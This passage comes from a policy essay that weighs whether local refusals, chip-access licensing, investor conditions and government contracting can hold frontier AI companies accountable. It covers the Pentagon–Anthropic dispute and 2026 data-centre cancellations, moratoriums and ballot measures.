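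The toolkit recommends a "time-bound" moratorium, though it also praises the Sanders bill, which has no end date. A fixed end date may make a moratorium easier to pass, but it weakens the pressure on companies. A developer with two years of construction already under way could wait out a two-year moratorium without conceding anything.

The case for refusal from below depends most on the premise that regulation is blocked. If Congress passed a strong AI law next year, Taylor would lose the main reason for stopping data centers instead of regulating what companies do in them. Residents would still have reason to object to noise, pollution or higher bills.

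### Access on a government's terms

A government can withhold inputs more selectively than a town can. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that governments allow only developers who submit to oversight to accumulate the huge numbers of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model. The government would decide company by company and would never refuse one that complied.

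Belfield describes four sets of requirements, which would become stricter as AI systems became more capable:

- **Training:** companies notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need permission to begin.
- **Security:** companies tell the government how they protect their models from theft, and later have to meet stricter standards.
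- **Data centres:** companies report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs. Auditors later receive usage reports, and inspectors may visit.
- **Release:** companies share the results of their safety tests. Independent bodies later run tests too, and a regulator may decide whether the company can release the model.

These rules would apply above a threshold of training compute, which was 10^26 arithmetic operations when Belfield wrote. He expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that the rules covered only a few systems. He would also extend the bargain to countries. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

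These demands come closer to accountability than most of those in the Sanders bill. A developer would have to explain its plans to a regulator with the power to stop them, and would know exactly how to regain access. A single government can also act without persuading thousands of residents or shareholders to cooperate, although it would need other governments' help once companies could train their models abroad.

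Belfield thinks the companies' dependence on compute matters most. He assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models and that only a few very large companies can afford them. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that trend failed, if developers found much more efficient algorithms, or if they learned to spread training across many sites. Each of these changes would make companies less dependent on large concentrations of chips, which would weaken any threat to withhold them.

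Belfield's proposed rule about who may accumulate chips is itself a regulation, so it does not fit easily with the complaint that regulation is blocked. A government that can't pass an AI law may be no better able to pass this rule. Taylor is looking for power that people can use when their government won't act, whereas Belfield wants to give a willing government a better way to enforce its rules. He thought concern about national security drove the 2024 rules, but the same concern can also lead a government to speed up its own companies for fear of falling behind a rival.

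### Refusal by owners and customers

In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues call on organizations that already do business with AI companies to help hold them to account. These include pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and asset managers, as well as the hospitals, banks, insurers and governments that buy AI systems. They write that refusing money is Parliament's oldest weapon and that the owners of capital hold the same one. English parliaments used to withhold taxes until the Crown had dealt with their complaints. But the comparison overstates investors' power, because Parliament was a single body and the Crown had few other lawful ways to raise a tax, while an AI company that one fund refuses can ask another.

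They want each company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who is responsible for letting it go ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI systems build new AI faster than anyone can check it? For an answer to be acceptable, the company must name a person and give a date and a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a way to stop the run or release that somebody has used or tested, or admit that nobody has.

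Rosenbacke and colleagues deliberately start with a small demand. They ask only for publication at first, and say they are not asking anyone to slow down. A supervisor with the power to halt dangerous work would come later, through a contract, and laws would follow. Publishing the names of the people who hold each power is a small burden for a company, so even a weak threat might be enough. But as they acknowledge, a public record by itself only helps outsiders demand an explanation, without giving them a way to impose consequences.

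Investors and customers are supposed to provide those consequences. A fund would publish which companies had answered and vote its shares accordingly. Eventually, funds would refuse to hold shares in a laboratory that couldn't answer, and hospitals would refuse to buy from it. A satisfactory answer would end the refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body to judge the answers, but it does not exist yet, so each fund or hospital would have to decide for itself. A company could then satisfy the least demanding of them and ignore the rest.

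The premise about broken promises matters most to this version. If laboratories reliably kept their costly commitments, nobody would need to make funding depend on them. A fund that invests in several laboratories can also set the same conditions for all of them, which no single laboratory can do. That would reduce each laboratory's fear of being the only one to slow down.

Investors' reasons for doing this are less clear. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that investors have bet on speed. They cite an estimate that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and conclude that the investors behind such spending won't let the companies slow down either. Yet they expect owners of capital to impose conditions, arguing that a large fund also owns shares in the banks, manufacturers and insurers that use AI. If an AI system repeats a bad decision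 a million times before anyone notices, the fund loses money across its whole portfolio, with no way to hedge. A trustee who ignored a publicly named risk could also face awkward questions about their legal duties. Customers have a different motive, since a hospital that can show who checked a system can adopt it faster and defend its decisions afterwards.

These motives are plausible, but investors and customers may not act on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that if they don't, the first company to answer will pay for better governance and get nothing in return. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they have some interest in its adoption.

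### Better-governed AI or less AI

People can support the same refusal and want different things from it. A refusal is conditional if certain terms would end it, and outright if no terms would. Belfield wants companies to continue developing frontier AI under supervision, as do Rosenbacke and colleagues, so their refusals are conditional. The American Association of University Professors backs the Sanders bill because it wants unionised jobs, strong labour standards and democratic public control of technology, reasons that also leave room for a settlement.

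Karpf wants local opposition to help burst what he considers a financial bubble. He argues that investors keep funding AI companies because the companies seem to be bringing a radically different future steadily closer. When local opposition slows construction, the companies no longer seem inevitable and investors stop funding them. He thinks a crash would leave the companies' leaders with less political power and give the public more say over the rules. A company can't end this opposition by making the town a better offer, because any deal that lets construction resume also helps sustain the bubble. Karpf wants better rules too, but he expects to win them after the crash, not in exchange for a building permit.

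The AI Now Institute also doubts that the build-out is needed on anything like its present scale. In *The Problem of Data Centers*, it cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make its AI build-out profitable. That is more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The institute's *Resisting AI Data Centers with Alli Finn and Matt Rodriguez* describes a better future with "way fewer AI data centers". The institute's toolkit still contains detailed conditions for data centres that do go ahead. For those on federal land, it explicitly offers the conditions as a fallback if Congress won't prohibit the data centres.

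Taylor is somewhere in between. She doesn't consider AI inherently good or bad, and thinks its best version would require a strong welfare state and labour and environmental protections. But she also wants people to be free to keep AI out of parts of their lives, and asks whether it should teach children or manage workers at all. She is wary of Sanders's idea of a public fund with a stake in AI companies, because she doesn't want Americans to own part of a "toxic asset".

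Suppose a company offered to let government auditors inspect a new data centre, submit its models for approval before release, pay all its own electricity costs and employ union labour. Belfield would have much of what he wants, and the professors' association might be satisfied too. Karpf and people who want far fewer data centres would have lost, because the company would have added another one and would still be building at full speed.

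Opponents who will never settle give a company less reason to concede, but they also make the threat of a long delay more believable, which can help those who would settle. A county board can benefit from this because it can issue the permit even if protesters remain unhappy.

Polls don't show which settlement the public would accept. Seven in ten Americans oppose data centres near them, according to a Gallup poll that Democracy Now! reported in 2026, but they could include both people who want quieter cooling fans and people who want no AI. The difference would matter even if the Sanders bill succeeded. One of the laws it calls for would let affected communities reject new data centres, so many towns might still refuse them after Congress had met every condition for ending the moratorium.

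## The case against relying on this leverage

Critics make five main objections to this strategy. Some think withholding inputs won't work, because governments will rescue the companies, campaigners have picked the wrong target, or development will move elsewhere. Others fear that it will work, and will give power to people who have no right to it or who will misuse it. The two kinds of objection can't both be true of the same input at the same time. If a county's refusal only sends a data centre to the next county, nobody needs to fear that county's power over AI. But a critic can consistently make both kinds about different inputs, such as by calling zoning boards powerless and ASML too powerful. And a refusal too weak to change a company's conduct can still do damage if it moves work to a less careful company.

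### Governments may rescue the companies

Dependence runs in both directions, as Emerson's paired equations allow. The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies have positioned themselves to be "too big to fail", meaning that their collapse would do so much harm that a government would prevent it. In figures from 2024 and early 2025, seven technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. The institute attributes much of this share to the AI boom and expects the boom's success or failure to move the whole stock market.

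American policy already treats AI as a national priority. In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites for fast data-centre construction, and President Trump cited data centres' demand for electricity when he ordered more coal mining. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, add that his administration has shown itself willing to override states' objections. (This Sanders is Nathan, a data scientist, not the senator.)

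A refusal that seriously hurt the companies would therefore also hurt pension savers, builders and chip makers, who would all press the government to end it. A company that expects this has less to fear from the refusal. In the earlier invented example, the company would accept any demand costing less than $675 million to avoid a one-in-four chance of 90 days without supplies. If it also saw an even chance that the government would restore supply on day 30, after ten days of losses, the expected time without supplies would fall to 50 days, and the most it would accept would fall to $375 million. It would still agree to a $100 million audit, but would now reject a demand costing $500 million.

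Campaigners can reply that a government that rescues a company may ask for something in return. The AI Now Institute compares government support for AI to the bailouts of banks and car makers, which were rarely popular, and considers AI more speculative and its public value less proven. Politicians who must defend a rescue to voters have a reason to attach conditions, though nothing forces them to.

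A government's ability to rescue the industry is also limited. It can open federal land within months, but it can't build a chipmaker equal to TSMC that quickly. It can protect the industry without protecting every company in it, since rivals could take over a failed developer's customers and data centres. The Trump administration supports AI construction, yet in 2026 it tried to cut a leading developer off from much of its business.

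### Data centres may be the wrong target

Schneier and Sanders accept that residents have good reasons to object to data centres, but they worry that the fight suits the companies, which would rather argue about how fast they can build than about how a school or hospital should use their products. The companies hope to capture much of the value that entire industries create, from customer service to law, and the market for business software alone is about twice the size of American firms' spending on data centres in 2026.

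The companies can also lose many of these fights without much harm. Campaigns seem to succeed most often against early-stage, speculative projects that developers might never have built anyway. Demand for large data centres might also fall as AI companies such as China's Z.ai make models smaller and Apple and Google help people run them on phones. Schneier and Sanders compare the building boom to the fibre-optic bubble of the early 2000s. They also point out, for people who mainly care about the climate, that heating buildings causes 10% of the world's carbon emissions, far more than AI does.

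Schneier and Sanders worry more about the concentration of wealth and power, which accountability in the narrow sense wouldn't necessarily reduce. A company could admit auditors, publish every test result and still dominate several industries. Such requirements might even help the largest firms, which can best afford to meet them. Schneier and Sanders suspect that Anthropic would benefit from the heavier regulation it supports, because it markets itself as ethical and compliant. They would rather see states regulate AI, governments tax AI computation, and the public control some AI systems. They also want public financing of elections, to limit what corporate money can buy.

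All of these remedies need legislators to act, so they face the same obstacle that led Taylor to data centres. Schneier and Sanders themselves call opposition to data centres a starting point, as Taylor hopes it will be, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. It depends on whether people who begin with a zoning dispute go on to campaign about taxes and corporate power or stop once they have won, and neither side offers evidence on that.

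The objection also applies mainly to sites. A hospital that refuses to buy an AI system until it knows who checked it is already arguing about how people should use the product. A tax on computation would probably be easier to collect while most computing happens in large, visible buildings, so its supporters have some reason to care who approves those buildings.

### Development may move to a less careful company or country

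A company that can't get what it needs in one place can look in another, and campaigners don't control where it ends up. It may choose a county with dirtier electricity. If only one developer accepts limits, its customers and researchers may leave for a rival that has none. When critics apply this argument to countries, they usually mean China:

1. The country that leads in frontier AI will gain a large economic and military advantage.
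2. China is close enough behind that a delay to American companies could cost the United States its lead.
3. Withholding inputs would delay American companies much more than Chinese ones.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse for the world, because Chinese developers or their government would take less care with AI or use it more aggressively.

If all four claims are right, a refusal could make American companies answer to the American public and still leave everyone less safe.

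Some evidence suggests that China is close behind the United States. The AI Now Institute cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which matched leading American models with far less computing. But if a developer can get that close with so little computing, an American company that loses a few data centres should also be able to get by with less. The institute thinks scale still determines who is at the frontier. In that case a delay in building would set American companies back further, but Chinese developers would need the same scarce chips to overtake them.

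Whether a refusal favours China depends on who refuses. A county in Michigan can only delay companies that want to build there, whereas ASML could refuse customers in any country. The Sanders bill's export ban and Belfield's international certification are both meant to limit any advantage to China, and would work much better if other governments cooperated.

The claim that Chinese developers are careless needs its own evidence. China is on Belfield's list of governments with frontier AI regulation, and developers within one country can differ in how careful they are. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to name the safeguards that American companies have and their Chinese competitors lack.

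The strength of this argument depends mostly on the size of the demand. If a Chinese developer were six months behind, a two-year moratorium could easily let it overtake American companies, but an audit that delayed a release by two weeks could not. The argument is therefore strong against a long national halt, or against Karpf's hope of bursting the bubble, but very weak against the questions that Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to answer. It also counts against any American law that would slow the companies, including the regulation that many critics of withholding say they prefer. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States, and if both governments accept it, neither will restrain its developers.

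### The holders may lack a mandate

A county board answers to the county's voters and a union answers to its members, but a frontier model can affect hundreds of millions of other people. Some of them, such as patients waiting for a new drug, would benefit from the model, and they cannot vote out the board members or union leaders who stopped it.

Each additional group with a veto also makes a project less likely to go ahead. If a project needs the agreement of ten groups, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing whatever the others do, it has only a 35% chance of going ahead. But when the groups can replace one another, the developer needs only one of them to agree. If it can ask ten counties for a site, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing, it has a 65% chance of finding one. The lack of a mandate is therefore a serious problem when a small group controls something nobody else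 can supply. It matters much less for most building sites, because no single county can stop the company.

Defenders of local refusal reply that today's decisions don't have a mandate either. Schneier and Sanders accuse AI companies of using their money to impose their plans against the popular will. They describe how officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build it.

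The reply that AI companies have no mandate either is correct, but it doesn't give their opponents one. A better defence of using this leverage depends on what its holders demand. Engineers who refuse to work until their employer publishes its safety tests are trying to give other people the means to judge it. If they refuse until the company adopts their own opinions about AI, they are only moving the decision from one small group to another. Deciding what to do with one's own labour is also different from controlling an industry, and an engineer doesn't need the public's permission to resign.

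### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The last objection is that those who hold this leverage can use it for their own ends. A threat that can make a company admit an auditor can also make it dismiss one. Investors could demand faster releases, and a government could demand the removal of safeguards it finds inconvenient. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried something close to the latter with Anthropic.

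American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns understandable but said no supplier would have "veto power" over his department. In his view, the company had no mandate to use its leverage this way,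 because military decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives".

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, but the company refused. He had threatened to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners. He had also said he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

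President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this included the cloud companies that rent computing power to Anthropic, if they also sold to the military. The formal designations that followed in March were narrower and concerned the Pentagon's own purchases.

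The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The government offered nothing to rebut the company's estimate.

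The Pentagon soon found other AI suppliers after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, as saying that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September. Users of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the new ChatGPT better than Claude, though he was not a neutral judge. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

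Anthropic failed two of the four tests when it tried to impose conditions as a supplier. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for six months while it looked for replacements, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the switch. Other developers were also willing to take the work. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

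#### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes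 Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, in which she wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the law in the Washington case covers risks from a much wider range of people than the law in the other case.

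| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |
| Position on 20 November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | In force for Pentagon contracts, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

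*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. Contractors can't safely rely on Claude in Pentagon work while either designation stands.

In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek,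 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because since 2018 the same court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Anthropic had gone public the day before and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

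#### State power and public accountability

An investment fund can refuse to invest its own money, but neither a fund nor a town can order other companies to stop dealing with an AI company, as a government can try to do. Hegseth tried to make every military contractor refuse to deal with Anthropic. Federal agencies obeyed within days. Lin temporarily blocked the California measures about a month later, and took another five months to reach a final ruling. A smaller company, or one that depended mainly on military sales, might not have survived that long without giving in.

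Even so, the Pentagon didn't get what it wanted from Anthropic. The company gave up the restrictions it considered less important and kept the two that Amodei said it could not "in good conscience" abandon. This fits the simple model of a threat, in which a company accepts demands that require small sacrifices and resists those that require large ones. But the successful share sale doesn't prove that Anthropic could have survived the full ban, because Lin's injunction had blocked much of the ban since March.

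The dispute supports the objection that leverage serves its holder, since the government used its power to remove a developer's limits on how it could use AI. The government's defenders would call this democratic control, because the president answers to voters and Anthropic's executives don't, and that is a serious argument about who should decide how an army fights. But the Pentagon's demand fails the fourth test, because it didn't require Anthropic to explain its decisions to the public or let outsiders check its models. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether a government that asked for an independent audit would have got one. It is even weaker evidence about towns or unions, which can't order thousands of other companies to join their refusal.

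In this dispute the Pentagon, not Anthropic, had to account for its actions. When Lin reviewed the designation, she found that the Pentagon's reasons were in a four-page memorandum that officials had written after the public announcement. She also found that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Supporters of withholding can answer the objection by spreading leverage among several holders and requiring each to publish its conditions in advance. Belfield's proposal includes the publication requirement. A government would find it harder to punish a critic under such a rule than under a general claim that it no longer trusts a company. But courts would still have to enforce the rule. In the Washington case, the supply-chain law required the Pentagon to follow certain procedures before excluding a supplier. The Pentagon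 did not follow them, and the majority called this a harmless error.

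## Electricity and building sites: what local and state refusals have done

A company that wants to build a data centre in the United States needs permission from several public bodies, and in 2026 many of them refused. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports figures from Relae showing that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

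### Who can refuse, and for how long

A developer usually starts with zoning. Local rules may allow data centres on industrial land automatically or require a special-use permit that elected officials can refuse. State agencies issue most air and water permits. The utility and the grid operator then decide when a site can connect, under rules set by a state commission.

Higher tariffs and lost tax breaks make a project more expensive without forbidding it. Texas, for example, exempts data-centre equipment from its 6.25% state sales tax if the owner invests at least $200 million over five years and creates at least 20 jobs (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). The exemption would save about $1.9 billion on the $30 billion of computing equipment in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt estimate. Owners replace their servers every few years, so repealing the exemption could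 also affect existing data centres.

| Point of refusal | Who decides | How long a refusal lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or special-use permit | Town, city or county officials, and sometimes voters | Until the developer changes the plan or the officials change their minds; temporary bans run from 180 days to ten years |
| Air and water permits | Usually a state environmental agency, sometimes a county one | Until the agency accepts an application; a Texas halt lasted eight weeks |
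| Grid connection | The utility and grid operator, under a state commission | Until they approve the connection; a Texas halt that began on 3 August 2026 was still in force in late November |
| Electricity tariff | The state utility commission | As long as the tariff applies |
| Tax exemption | The state legislature, sometimes with local governments | Until the legislature restores it |

Most of these powers only work before construction. State law often protects a project that already has its approvals, even if voters later ban new ones. Electricity is a partial exception, because a utility must keep supplying it after construction. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off data centres in an emergency. Legislators passed it to prevent a repeat of the 2021 winter blackouts, in which more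 than 200 people died.

### Blocked projects and built ones

Local opposition blocked or stalled 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to the most widely quoted figure. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) attributes the count to Miquel Vila of 10a Labs, who runs the tracker Data Center Watch. The tracker's own summary, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, gives $152 billion in one place and at least $156 billion in another, and the larger total covers only projects with publicly disclosed values.

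Of the 48 projects counted as "blocked or stalled", 31 were cancelled and 17 were delayed, according to Vila in Industrial Info Resources' *Data center opposition growing across states* (2026). The split by dollar value may be different. In the tracker's first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, delayed projects accounted for $46 billion of the total and cancelled projects for $18 billion.

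The research service Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Its count of 25 is reasonably close to Vila's 31. The trackers' figures for 2026 differ more. Relae valued the projects stopped in the third quarter at $64 billion, while Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put cancellations for the same quarter at about $130 billion. Heatmap thinks even its total of $260 billion for the first nine months is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

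Developers started building far more data centre capacity than they cancelled. The projects that Heatmap Pro recorded as cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW. Developers began building about 5 GW in the second quarter of that year alone, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which uses satellite images to see when foundations and steel go in. The pace more than doubled in the following year. Cleanview estimates that the data centres started so far in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, nearly four times the value of the projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled.

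Even that comparison probably overstates the opponents' effect if Schneier and Sanders are right that campaigns mostly defeat speculative projects, which might never have been built anyway. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis criticises a similar estimate, that half the capacity due in 2026 faces delay or cancellation, for relying on speculative early-stage projects by inexperienced developers. Texas has many such projects. By August its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 GW, about five times the grid's record demand. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW from its first group study.

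Construction slowed before the November elections. Developers started building 8.4 GW of data centers in the third quarter, down from a record 11.7 GW in the second. But October was the second-busiest month on record, and three buildings made up more than a third of its 4.6 GW: one for Anthropic in West Virginia, one for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan, and one for Microsoft in Texas. So far the opposition seems to have harmed speculative developers more than frontier companies.

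New limits on data centres may even help companies that already have capacity. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that such limits protect existing data centres from competition, so their owners may be able to charge higher rents. That would help Google but hurt a specialist developer whose lease is about to end.

### Statewide halts

A state can block many sites at once, so its refusal should be harder to avoid than a local one. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide data centre moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed one by executive order. For up to a year, the state can't issue environmental permits to new or expanded data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The order doesn't cover local permits, applications that were already complete, or sites used mainly for research, medicine,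 education or manufacturing, according to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. The halt ends when New York finishes writing new standards, so AI companies can't end it early.

New York had nearly 12 GW of data centres waiting to connect to the grid in May, a small fraction of the queue in Texas, so Texas is the better test of whether a state can hurt the industry.

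On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had previously welcomed data centres, ordered an audit of all those seeking a grid connection. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, stopped its first group study of large users that day and stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt their permits. An automated system kept issuing some construction permits, so the agency suspended those and made applicants file on paper.

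Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permits resumed. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the separate halt on grid connections had ended, although several news reports said Texas had lifted its freeze. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, and regulators will discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office in January, so a developer that waited for Abbott's halt to end may face another one.

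A national halt remains much less likely. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill has not become law. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 supporters of a federal moratorium who won seats in Congress in November. That is less than a tenth of Congress, and Trump could veto the bill even if it passed.

### The votes of November 2026

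On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Some outlets counted as many as 47 measures, partly because they disagreed about what to include.

Restrictions won 77% of the vote, but Slade and colleagues counted only about 266,000 votes in all, so most of these places were small. Many of the measures were narrower than a ban. A common one in the Midwest limited new sites to 25 megawatts, and some measures lasted only 180 days. However, Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio voted for outright bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one of the strictest measures, in Kansas, prohibits for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons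 of water a day.

The votes for governor may matter more. Cleanview finds that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and that these states hold 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity. If all nine acted together, a company would have much more trouble finding another site. But they have not agreed on a common demand, and a state that drops out could attract the projects the others refuse.

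### Moving to another site

*New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026) quotes Jay Neveloff, a property lawyer, as saying that the market "simply cannot be stopped" and would leave reluctant states behind. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developers didn't need to move, because their lawsuit had forced the township to settle. Construction of the third building there began in October.

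Federal land gives developers another way round a local refusal. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, recommended rejecting a data centre on city land. The developer had also asked the federal Bureau of Land Management to let it build one on nearby federal land, in place of a planned solar farm. The bureau agreed in June without a new environmental review. An appeals board halted the approval in September, and in October the Interior Department sent the decision back to the bureau, according to the KVNF opinion piece *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026). Five months after the commission's recommendation, the developer still had no secure right to build on the federal land.

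Developers are now seeking federal land in six western states for at least 17 data-centre campuses, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. The federal government could also overrule the states. Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that Trump already has the legal tools to do so, though no court has yet tested that claim against New York's order.

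A company that moves a project abroad is beyond the reach of American governors, but it may face similar conditions there, as in Ireland. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity through a government competition. A company also needs American permission to export advanced chips to some countries. When a county refuses a project, moving it to the next county is usually much faster than moving it abroad.

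### Generating power on site

A company that can't get a grid connection can generate its own electricity. In the summer of 2024, xAI opened its Colossus data centre in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could supply all the power it needed, and made up the difference with mobile gas turbines. It ran the turbines without air permits. The county health department considered that turbines on a site for less than a year didn't need permits, which environmental groups disputed.

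In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines on the site in aerial photographs. A 150-megawatt grid connection opened in May, and xAI began removing some of the turbines. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation represented by the law center, notified xAI that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. The county granted the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July, and local groups appealed.

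By then the turbines had been running for about a year. Only a refusal in the summer of 2024 could have stopped xAI from opening the site, and the permit process began months later. xAI has since used the same approach in Mississippi, where it installed eight converted jet engines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

Opponents in Memphis did not stop Colossus, but Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement to the Black-led groups that challenged xAI's pollution there. This gives some support to Taylor's view that a local campaign can gain political strength even if it fails to stop a building.

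The main constraint on generating power on site is delivery time, not price. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by late 2025 buyers were waiting several years for one. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells arrive sooner, which helps explain xAI's interest in old jet engines. Transformers come from more manufacturers, but a supplier's blog post, Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, puts the wait for large ones at 128 to 144 weeks (about two and a half years). Switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, takes 45 to 80 weeks.

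These shortages can strengthen or weaken a local refusal. A company with no turbines on order can't easily get around a grid operator's refusal by generating its own power. But if it must wait two years for a transformer anyway, a six-month zoning delay at the start may set the project back very little.

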